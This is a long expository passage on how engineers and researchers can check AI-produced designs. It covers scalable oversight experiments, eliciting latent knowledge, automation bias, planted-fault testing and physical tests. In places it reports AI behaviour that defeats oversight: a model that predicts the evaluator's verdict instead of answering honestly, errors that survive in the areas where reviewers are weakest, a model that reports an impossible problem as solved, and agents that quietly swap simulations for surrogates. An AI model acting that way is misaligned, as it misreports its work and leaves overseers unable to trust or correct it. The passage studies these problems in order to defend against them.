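Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another without these prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions, it accepted 15 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 67 per cent of the right ones. On 513 questions from a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and only 25 per cent of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the hard test, but Gemini still accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers. Questioning without prescribed checks seems to help only when the questioner knows enough to follow the replies.

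### Scoring assisted reviewers against experts

To test these methods, researchers need tasks that the reviewer can't judge alone but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, let ordinary people use the model to do it, and have experts mark the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with answer keys instead of live experts. One group of participants answered difficult exam questions, and another had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

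| Percentage of answers right | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but each figure for people comes from only four participants. The team had left out one person from each group who did very well unaided, since the experiment requires people who need help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. An engineer with an untestable design doesn't get that feedback.

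The participants' methods may be more useful to engineers than their scores. In the reading task, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story. A reviewer can likewise ask for the drawing or the clause of a design code that supports a claim. With the exam questions, participants had less to check the model's claims against, and they sometimes believed false ones that it stated confidently. Even when the group's vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19 per cent of the time.

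Question answering is also easier than design review in one important way, because somebody has already chosen the question. An exam score is weak evidence of whether a reviewer or critic would think to ask about the hoist.

Some design decisions, such as which of two concepts deserves six months of development, have no known correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar judgement by having models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

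The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models scored within the range expected from chance. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Still, the results give engineers little reason to let a model choose between concepts, whereas they can check a critic's objection to a calculation.

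### Errors that gather where reviewers are weakest

Bowkis and colleagues' main objection is that training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. This objection applies to all these methods. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with hard-to-read programs.

Suppose an AI's designs contain 100 errors. Half are obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and half are subtle errors, of which they catch 10 per cent. The reviewers catch 50 and miss 50. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The reviewers now catch 9 and miss 41. The designs have improved, but reviewers who still believe they catch half of all errors will think they missed only 9.

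AI critics may help if they catch errors that people miss, but developers who train the designing AI on the critics' objections will restart the same process. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to look for, and that reviewers pressed to check a lot of AI work will miss more.

Their argument concerns tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed and nobody can safely learn from failure. Anthropic researchers who used AI to reduce known faults in language models reply that their work was comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measured success. Engineering includes both kinds of task, depending on whether the result can be tested directly.

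Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by having one team hide errors in a body of work while another tries to find them with AI help. An engineering firm could do this with its own designs to see which kinds of errors its reviewers miss.

### Asking the AI what it knows

An AI that produces a design may have information about a fault that is hidden from every critic and reviewer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is named after the problem of getting a model to report such information truthfully, which it illustrates with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted picture looks best. In some sequences, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the picture still looks perfect. To predict that picture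 correctly, the AI must in some way represent what happened to the diamond. More cameras would help, but the AI's search could still find sequences that fool all of them.

Engineers could face the same situation with a pressure vessel. Suppose an AI designs the vessel, decides where to put its 12 strain gauges and predicts that all of them will read normal. It might predict this because the vessel is sound, or because a crack will grow where there is no gauge.

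Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal calculations. Developers would train it on cases that people fully understand, but two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* would report what the model represents about the diamond, while a *human simulator* would report what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers would match when people can tell what happened and differ when the fake is convincing. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would do better because it reproduces them.

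No general solution is known. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, ran a prize competition that received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a limit on what training can guarantee. If a training method depends only on how well the AI's answers score, it may produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. This can happen even when the feedback is right in every training case, if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally under that feedback will predict the verdict instead of answering honestly.

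The first result is that such an AI *may* emerge, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal calculations. *Probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, have had some success. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes could often recover the right answer from the middle of the network even when the output was wrong. But these researchers had created the errors themselves and knew what to look for. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people who question it describe the world with the same variables. An AI that represents a vessel in terms no engineer uses may have no variable that corresponds neatly to "crack".

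### Training on easy cases

Since people can't label the hard cases, developers often train AI on easy ones and hope that the behaviour carries over to the hard ones. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using programs that an engineer can check. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These lead to different judgements only when a program has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

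Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to influence which of these a model learns. They trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and rewarded it for agreeing even with wrong answers. Each training example included a label stating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen in training. On average it approved 22 per cent of wrong sums, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained without labels, but three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement. The researchers could measure this because they knew the answers to the sums. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

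To check whether training has carried over to hard cases, an engineer needs some whose answers became known later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research whose results appeared after the AI's training data ended. In engineering, failure investigations and dismantled machines could provide such cases.

The most informative cases are those that the original reviewers got wrong. Suppose a firm now knows which of its 200 old designs were faulty, and its reviewers had judged 180 of them correctly. An AI that perfectly imitates the reviewers would score 90 per cent but get all of the other 20 wrong. An AI that judges 15 of those 20 correctly must be doing something other than copying the reviewers' verdicts.

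The AI could still be imitating a more careful reviewer, so the result is a reason to trust it only on faults about as hard to find as those in the 20 cases. The firm's records may also list a design as sound because nobody has found its fault, in which case an AI that correctly reported the fault would lose a mark.

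## Why reviewers trust answers they cannot check

A firm's reviewers may have judged 180 of 200 old designs correctly and still do much worse when reviewing an AI's work. One reason is automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice, and its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Because of this bias, reviewers can end up approving work without checking it, even if they have worked hard and feel sure of the result.

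### Busy reviewers who miss the fault

The most detailed recent experiment comes from software, where researchers can plant an error and know whether anyone found it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code contained a silent error but still passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

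They fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. Most of the others did some checking of their own:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not one the error affected | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
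| Fixed the error | 28 |

One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and testing with a cancelled charge could not reveal it. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying failed attempts. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for failed ones, though some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the error. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

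Reviewers should record which check would have failed if the design were wrong. If a factory platform was designed without accounting for its hoist, for example, "compared the list of loads with the mechanical drawings" is a useful entry, unlike "checked the loads", because it names a check that would have revealed the missing hoist.

### Justified reliance and overreliance

An engineer can reasonably rely on an AI's bolt calculation if the AI has done well in tests on the same kind of bolt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*.

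How often a reviewer agrees with the AI doesn't measure how well the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and two reviewers each agree with it 80 per cent of the time. The first accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which is what we would expect from someone who approved 80 answers at random without reading them.

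*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a better measure, which requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. It counts only the cases in which the two answers differ:

overreliance = switches to a wrong AI answer / cases where the AI was wrong

under-reliance = refusals to switch to a right AI answer / cases where the AI was right

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree 30 times, and the AI is right in 20 of those cases. If the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong, underreliance is 25 per cent (5 of 20) and overreliance is 40 per cent (4 of 10).

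Some reviewers are instead biased against AI-written work. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that an AI had written the fix they preferred, they tended to switch to the human one regardless of its technical merit. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), by contrast, disclosing AI use didn't bias ratings of code, though a label giving the author's seniority did. A firm can't assume that its reviewers are too trusting or too suspicious until it has measured their bias.

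### What makes an unchecked answer convincing

A fluent statement can seem right because it resembles the requirement. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, much like a plausibility condition. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

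In one example, a program has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The AI's assertion compares only unequal numbers, so it would reject the correct result for a list whose only close pair is two fives. The assertion reads much like the requirement, and ten programmers who thought aloud in a follow-up study often compared the two phrase by phrase.

Adding plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, yet they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. The AI's report may also leave out the most important fact. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) shows that a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved.

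A good record on easy cases can mislead a reviewer too. Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of standard joints right but only 70 per cent of unusual ones, and 5 per cent of joints are unusual. The reviewer sees a system that is right nearly 98 per cent of the time, but the unusual joints account for 61 per cent of its errors.

Reviewers may become less careful after seeing the AI succeed just once. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task in which the AI had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people had the intervening task, so this result is only suggestive.

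Reviewers who follow bad advice make larger errors under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. A time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it left the wrong estimates further from the truth.

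In process control, evidence of a mistake may also come late. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes air separation plant training in which an automated operator deliberately made wrong decisions. The two human operators needed at least 114 seconds to take over, partly because the effects of a wrong decision take time to appear.

### Wrong advice to medical experts

Medicine offers some of the clearest measurements of how experts respond to wrong AI advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

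| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate in their diagnoses than they were without help.

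An AI can also mislead reviewers by reporting no problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Similarly, an engineer might look less closely at a weld if a stress plot shows no problem there.

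The effect probably carries over to engineering, but the percentages may not. The mammography suggestions were simulated, and 30 per cent of those shown after the radiologists had come to trust them were wrong. Rating a mammogram also takes judgement, whereas an engineer can often recalculate a stress. But a radiologist can see the whole image, while the evidence against an engineering answer may be in a drawing the reviewer has not opened.

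### When explanations help

Explanations can still be very useful. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found this at a Siemens electronics factory, where workers each inspected 200 product images for defects such as missing or wrong components, making 9,600 assessments in all. Every worker saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product. An experiment with radiologists looking for lung lesions shared part of this design. In both groups, some participants also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

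| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The heatmaps improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sound cases and on faulty ones) in both groups without slowing anyone down. But the radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions, so their balanced accuracy rose only because they followed more correct ones.

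A likely reason is that the workers could check the heatmap more easily than the radiologists could. A worker can compare the marked spot with the faultless product and see that a component is missing. Radiologists have no picture of the same patient's chest without the lesion.

Other evidence fits this reading. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, so people check more when it takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem. An engineer should therefore ask for an explanation that makes the answer easier to check, such as one that gives a drawing number beside every load. Even that wouldn't reveal the hoist the AI overlooked, because the explanation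 would cover only what the AI used.

### Several signatures on one check

Firms often add reviewers when they doubt a review. If three people each catch 70 per cent of faults and work independently, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If the second and third sign without checking because they assume the first did, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

The number of recorded software reviews can be a poor guide to how much checking took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and only 16 per cent had a human reviewer. In projects with both kinds of author, humans reviewed about 30 per cent of the AI-written changes and 31 per cent of the human-written ones, so the low rate doesn't simply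 reflect neglect of AI work. The content of the reviews differed more, with 26 per cent of human comments on AI-written changes in those projects being instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2 per cent on human-written changes. Many of the remaining comments may have involved no checking either, since the researchers counted "thanks" and "done" as human review.

Thin review doesn't always let more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked what developers at one company did in the week after submitting a change. They submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after other changes, but they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically with repairs. The measure is crude because a fix may not have concerned the earlier change.

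Extra reviewers can't help if they all read the same incomplete file. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this for automated monitors. If a sound case and a faulty one leave identical records, no number of monitors reading only those records can judge both correctly. The same logic applies to engineers who all read only the AI's list of loads.

Agreement between AI systems can add to reviewers' false confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams received answers from two AIs. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

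AI-written reviews can also direct a person's attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which such reviews increased the number of minor faults that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight has to be somebody's explicit task, and that this person needs the ability to recognise an error and the power to intervene. Otherwise, oversight creates only an illusion of control. On a sign-off sheet, each reviewer could name the documents they opened and the claim they tested. For example, one would sign for the list of loads after reading the mechanical drawings, and another for the connection strengths after recalculating them. A blank line would show that nobody had done that check.

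### Answering first, pausing and showing uncertainty

Reviewers can protect their judgement by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this order with people interpreting X-ray images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. These losses are far smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, but the tasks differed and nobody in the X-ray study saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the order helped.

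A recorded first answer also makes the AI's influence measurable. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

The weight a reviewer gives the AI's answer is 0 if the reviewer ignores it and 1 if the reviewer adopts it. The average was about 0.3 in earlier research and 0.54 in a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk. Suppose a reviewer calculates that the beam above the glass will sag by 10 millimetres, sees the AI's figure of 2 and settles on 6. The weight is (6 − 10)/(2 − 10) = 0.5. A sag of 6 millimetres is wrong for both kinds of support, although splitting the difference is often sensible when two people estimate a quantity by eye. The reviewer should find out why the answers differ.

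Producing a first answer for a whole design may take a reviewer as long as the original work. The reviewer can instead write down a few expected results, such as the largest load and the place most likely to fail.

Making people pause or justify their decision has had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such interruptions on 199 people. On average, they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, and helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on 373 people in which three interruptions did not reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

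The wording of a review question seems to affect how much reviewers over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. One group had to examine the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Examining assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both worked no better than examining assumptions alone. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it worked less well, so a firm that chooses review questions by staff preference could choose less effective ones. For the platform, "What does this list of loads assume?" is a promising question because one assumption is that the list is complete.

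In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), showing people the AI's confidence made them agree more with both right and wrong advice, and they did no better than people working alone. Three other methods took into account the person's likelihood of being right about each case as well as the AI's. People using these methods did better than people working alone, and they agreed with wrong advice less than people who saw only the AI's confidence. To use these methods, an engineering firm would need to know how well each reviewer and the AI do on similar problems, and it often has no such record for designs that can't be tested directly.

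### Planting known faults

A firm can test how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some in the work it gives them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol for testing AI evaluators in science that would also suit human reviewers. It starts with a case whose answer somebody has verified and adds copies that each differ from it in one fact. The evaluator first gets a neutral request to assess the case, then a message that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally a request to look for inconsistencies line by line.

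Lavinda tried this with ChatGPT on a student chemistry experiment. ChatGPT found three of the five planted faults after the neutral request and all five after a prompt that claimed the teaching assistant had doubts. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound case but kept the correct result. There was only one run per case, so the pilot demonstrates the method but can't establish how reliable ChatGPT is.

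The sound case is also essential for testing people, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted fault. The neutral request matters because it is closest to an ordinary review. Lavinda also scores detection and repair separately. One variant gave the amount of a starting material as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT eventually identified the wrong unit but kept a yield of 51.2 per cent, although the corrected yield is about 55.5 per cent.

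Suppose a firm plants 20 faults in the platform's design file and a reviewer catches 14, or 70 per cent. With only 20 faults, the 95 per cent interval for the reviewer's long-run catch rate is wide, from about 46 to 88 per cent. A reviewer who catches 46 per cent of such faults in the long run would still catch 14 or more out of 20 about one time in 40, and one who catches 88 per cent would catch 14 or fewer about as often.

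If the same review also found 7 real faults, the firm can estimate how many remain:

real faults found × planted faults missed / planted faults caught = 7 × 6/14 = 3

The estimate is about 8 at one end of the interval and about 1 at the other. Chance also affected which real faults the reviewer found, which widens the range further.

This estimate is reliable only if planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. Dissanayake and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Participants fixed the silent error 75 per cent of the time in one task but only 8 per cent of the time in another, a difference that pilot tests hadn't revealed. If a reviewer catches 75 per cent of the planted faults but only 8 per cent of the real ones, finding 7 real faults suggests that about 80 remain, while the formula gives 2 or 3.

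The assumption is especially doubtful for AI errors. People plant faults they can imagine, and reviewers with the same training can probably imagine them too. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that the AI errors that survive training on human approval are the ones reviewers tend to miss. *Buildrix* (2026), a set of building-engineering tasks for AI agents, reports that failures become less visible as models get stronger. In one task, agents replaced the building simulations with surrogate models. Changing numbers in a finished report would not reproduce that kind of error.

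A changed number also tends to contradict the rest of the file, whereas an AI that starts from a wrong premise may make everything else agree with it. ChatGPT did this with the 2.75 litres when it treated a different ingredient as the limiting one and got an ordinary-looking yield. A firm can imitate such errors by planting the fault in the AI's input. For example, it could remove the hoist from the drawings it gives the AI, have the AI redesign the platform, and give reviewers the new design with the original drawings.

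Reviewers who expect planted faults may also look harder than usual. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. One participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the rise, but an announced test probably overstates how many faults reviewers catch in everyday work. A firm can reduce this overestimate by planting a few faults in ordinary work throughout the year, as long as somebody outside the review keeps a list and removes them before anyone builds from the file.

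The firm should also compare its estimate with the faults that turn up later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording what kind of human review each piece of AI-generated work had, which defects emerged, how severe they were and how long they took to appear. If the estimate was 3 remaining faults and the installers find 9, the planted faults were too easy to find. This correction may come too late for a pump that nobody opens or a joint that has to last fifty years.

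## Physical tests of designs and sampled inspection of diagnoses

Engineers need physical evidence about such a joint or pump soon enough to use it. When the decisive test is practical, as it was for the Princeton radio chips and the entanglement experiment built in Nanjing, they should run it. Otherwise, they can test a joint under conditions that simulate fifty years of service, and they can open a sample of the pumps. They then need a reason to think that the joint's results apply to actual service, or that the sample's results apply to the unopened pumps.

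### Tests that stand in for full use

The simplest test of an AI-designed footbridge joint is to load a sample in a rig. The result applies to the bridge if the rig loads and holds the joint as the bridge will. Engineers know how familiar joints pass load to the parts around them, but an unfamiliar joint may flex more than usual and overload those parts. A rig that clamps both ends of the joint hides this, much as the simulation with rigid ends hid the beam's sag. Testing the joint together with the parts around it would reveal the problem.

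A scale model can show how a whole bridge behaves if the important effects shrink in the right proportions. Weight depends on volume and strength on cross-section, so a model one tenth the size, in the same steel, has only a tenth of the stress from its own weight. Engineers correct for this by hanging extra weights on the model, but they correct only for effects they expect to matter. A latticed AI-designed deck that vibrates in the wind could pass this test and still fail at full size, because the extra weights don't scale the airflow.

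A proof load tests the actual joint instead of a sample. The engineer briefly loads it beyond anything expected in service, and if it survives, it can't contain a crack long enough to break it at that load. For a small crack, the critical length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress, so

critical crack length in service / longest crack that could survive the test = (proof load / service load)².

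In the earlier joint, cracks grow by at most 0.5 millimetres a year and become dangerous at 20 millimetres. If the joint survives 1.5 times the service load, any crack in it is shorter than 20/1.5² = 8.9 millimetres and will take at least 22 years to become dangerous. The earlier proof assumed a starting crack of at most 2 millimetres. Confirming that with a load test would take 3.2 times the service load, enough to damage many sound joints. The test result also applies only to cracks that the load pulls open, and only at the temperature of the test. An unusual joint might be weakest under a sideways load that nobody tested, or in cold weather, when the steel is more brittle.

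Accelerated ageing uses harsh conditions to compress time. For many chemical processes, raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ (in kelvin) speeds up the damage by a factor of

e<sup>(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)</sup>,

where E is the energy barrier to the reaction and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts per kelvin. If the joint's protective coating breaks down with a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, it ages about 111 times as fast at 80 °C as at 20 °C, and 165 days in an oven represent 50 years. If the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same 165 days represent only 13 years.

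Heat also has to speed up the process that will destroy the joint in use. An oddly shaped joint may have a pocket that collects rainwater and rusts from the inside. A hot, dry oven keeps the pocket dry, so the rust never starts.

As AI speeds up design, physical tests will take up more of the schedule. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023) describes a process at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that takes metal parts from requirements to fabrication in one or two days. An ageing test still takes months, so it makes sense to start with the quick tests that the design is most likely to fail.

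### Limited first use and conditions for stopping

After these tests, a city could open the bridge to a limited number of people, with strain gauges on the joints and an inspection every month. This protects people only if damage to a joint can be detected before the joint fails. A slowly growing crack can be detected, but a brittle fracture may happen without warning. The trial must also include the conditions that matter, because a mild winter with small crowds is poor evidence of how the bridge would perform during a festival in a hard frost.

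If the AI chose where to put the gauges, as it did for the pressure vessel, engineers should add some where it predicts that nothing will happen.

Before the trial begins, they should also write down the conditions for stopping it, because it is tempting to explain away a strange reading afterwards. They should stop if any reading falls outside the predicted range, even in the direction that seems safe. If the AI predicts a strain of 400 parts per million and the gauge shows 250, the joint may look stronger than expected, but another part is probably carrying the missing load. They should also stop after any failure of an unpredicted kind, however small, because it shows that the tests were designed around an incomplete list of failures.

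### An antenna and a rocket engine

NASA physically tested a computer-generated antenna before sending it into orbit. Two evolutionary programs, which repeatedly vary designs and keep the best, produced antennas for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe how the team built the best antenna from each program and tested them alongside a helix that a contractor had designed by hand. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of helices.

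The evolved antennas were already in flight-qualification testing when the mission's requirements changed, according to Tech Briefs. The team adjusted the programs, mostly the scoring. Within a month, it had evolved new designs and built and tested two prototypes. NASA approved one and installed flight versions. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

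Good measurements of the earlier antennas couldn't qualify the new ones, even though nearly the same programs had produced both. The antennas also suited staged testing, because engineers need only an afternoon to measure how an antenna radiates, and the mock-up reproduced the most important object near the antenna, the body of the spacecraft.

A more recent rocket engine programme shows how much harder it is to carry results from small scale to large. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, used its design software Noyron to produce a copper engine for 3D printing. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports a short firing to confirm the engine's initial performance, then a long-duration burn. In *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), Airborne Engineering, which runs the test site, confirms the long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust. The University of Sheffield writes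 that the software designed the engine without human intervention, though the university's team had given LEAP 71 practical feedback during the software's development.

3D Printing Industry reports that LEAP 71 went on to test engines with 1.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons of thrust, then methane engines with 20 kilonewtons, and planned to reach about ten times that thrust in 2026. At the same chamber pressure, an engine with ten times the thrust is about 3.2 times as wide, and its chamber resonates at less than a third of the frequency. Combustion can amplify pressure waves at a chamber's resonant frequencies until they destroy the engine, so smooth burning in a small engine doesn't establish that a large one will burn smoothly.

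### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

A successful firing shows that an engine can work, but says very little about how often it will fail. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. After n trials without a failure, for n above 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a single trial without a failure, the exact bound is 95 per cent, because an engine that fails 19 times in 20 has a 5 per cent chance of passing once. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes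 about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft computers with a target failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, one computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 computers running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem.

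One approach is to extrapolate from the improvement as programmers fix faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six versions. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Another approach is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, because at a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure shrinks to 1.3 years. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests can't run much faster than real time. Someone also has to determine whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

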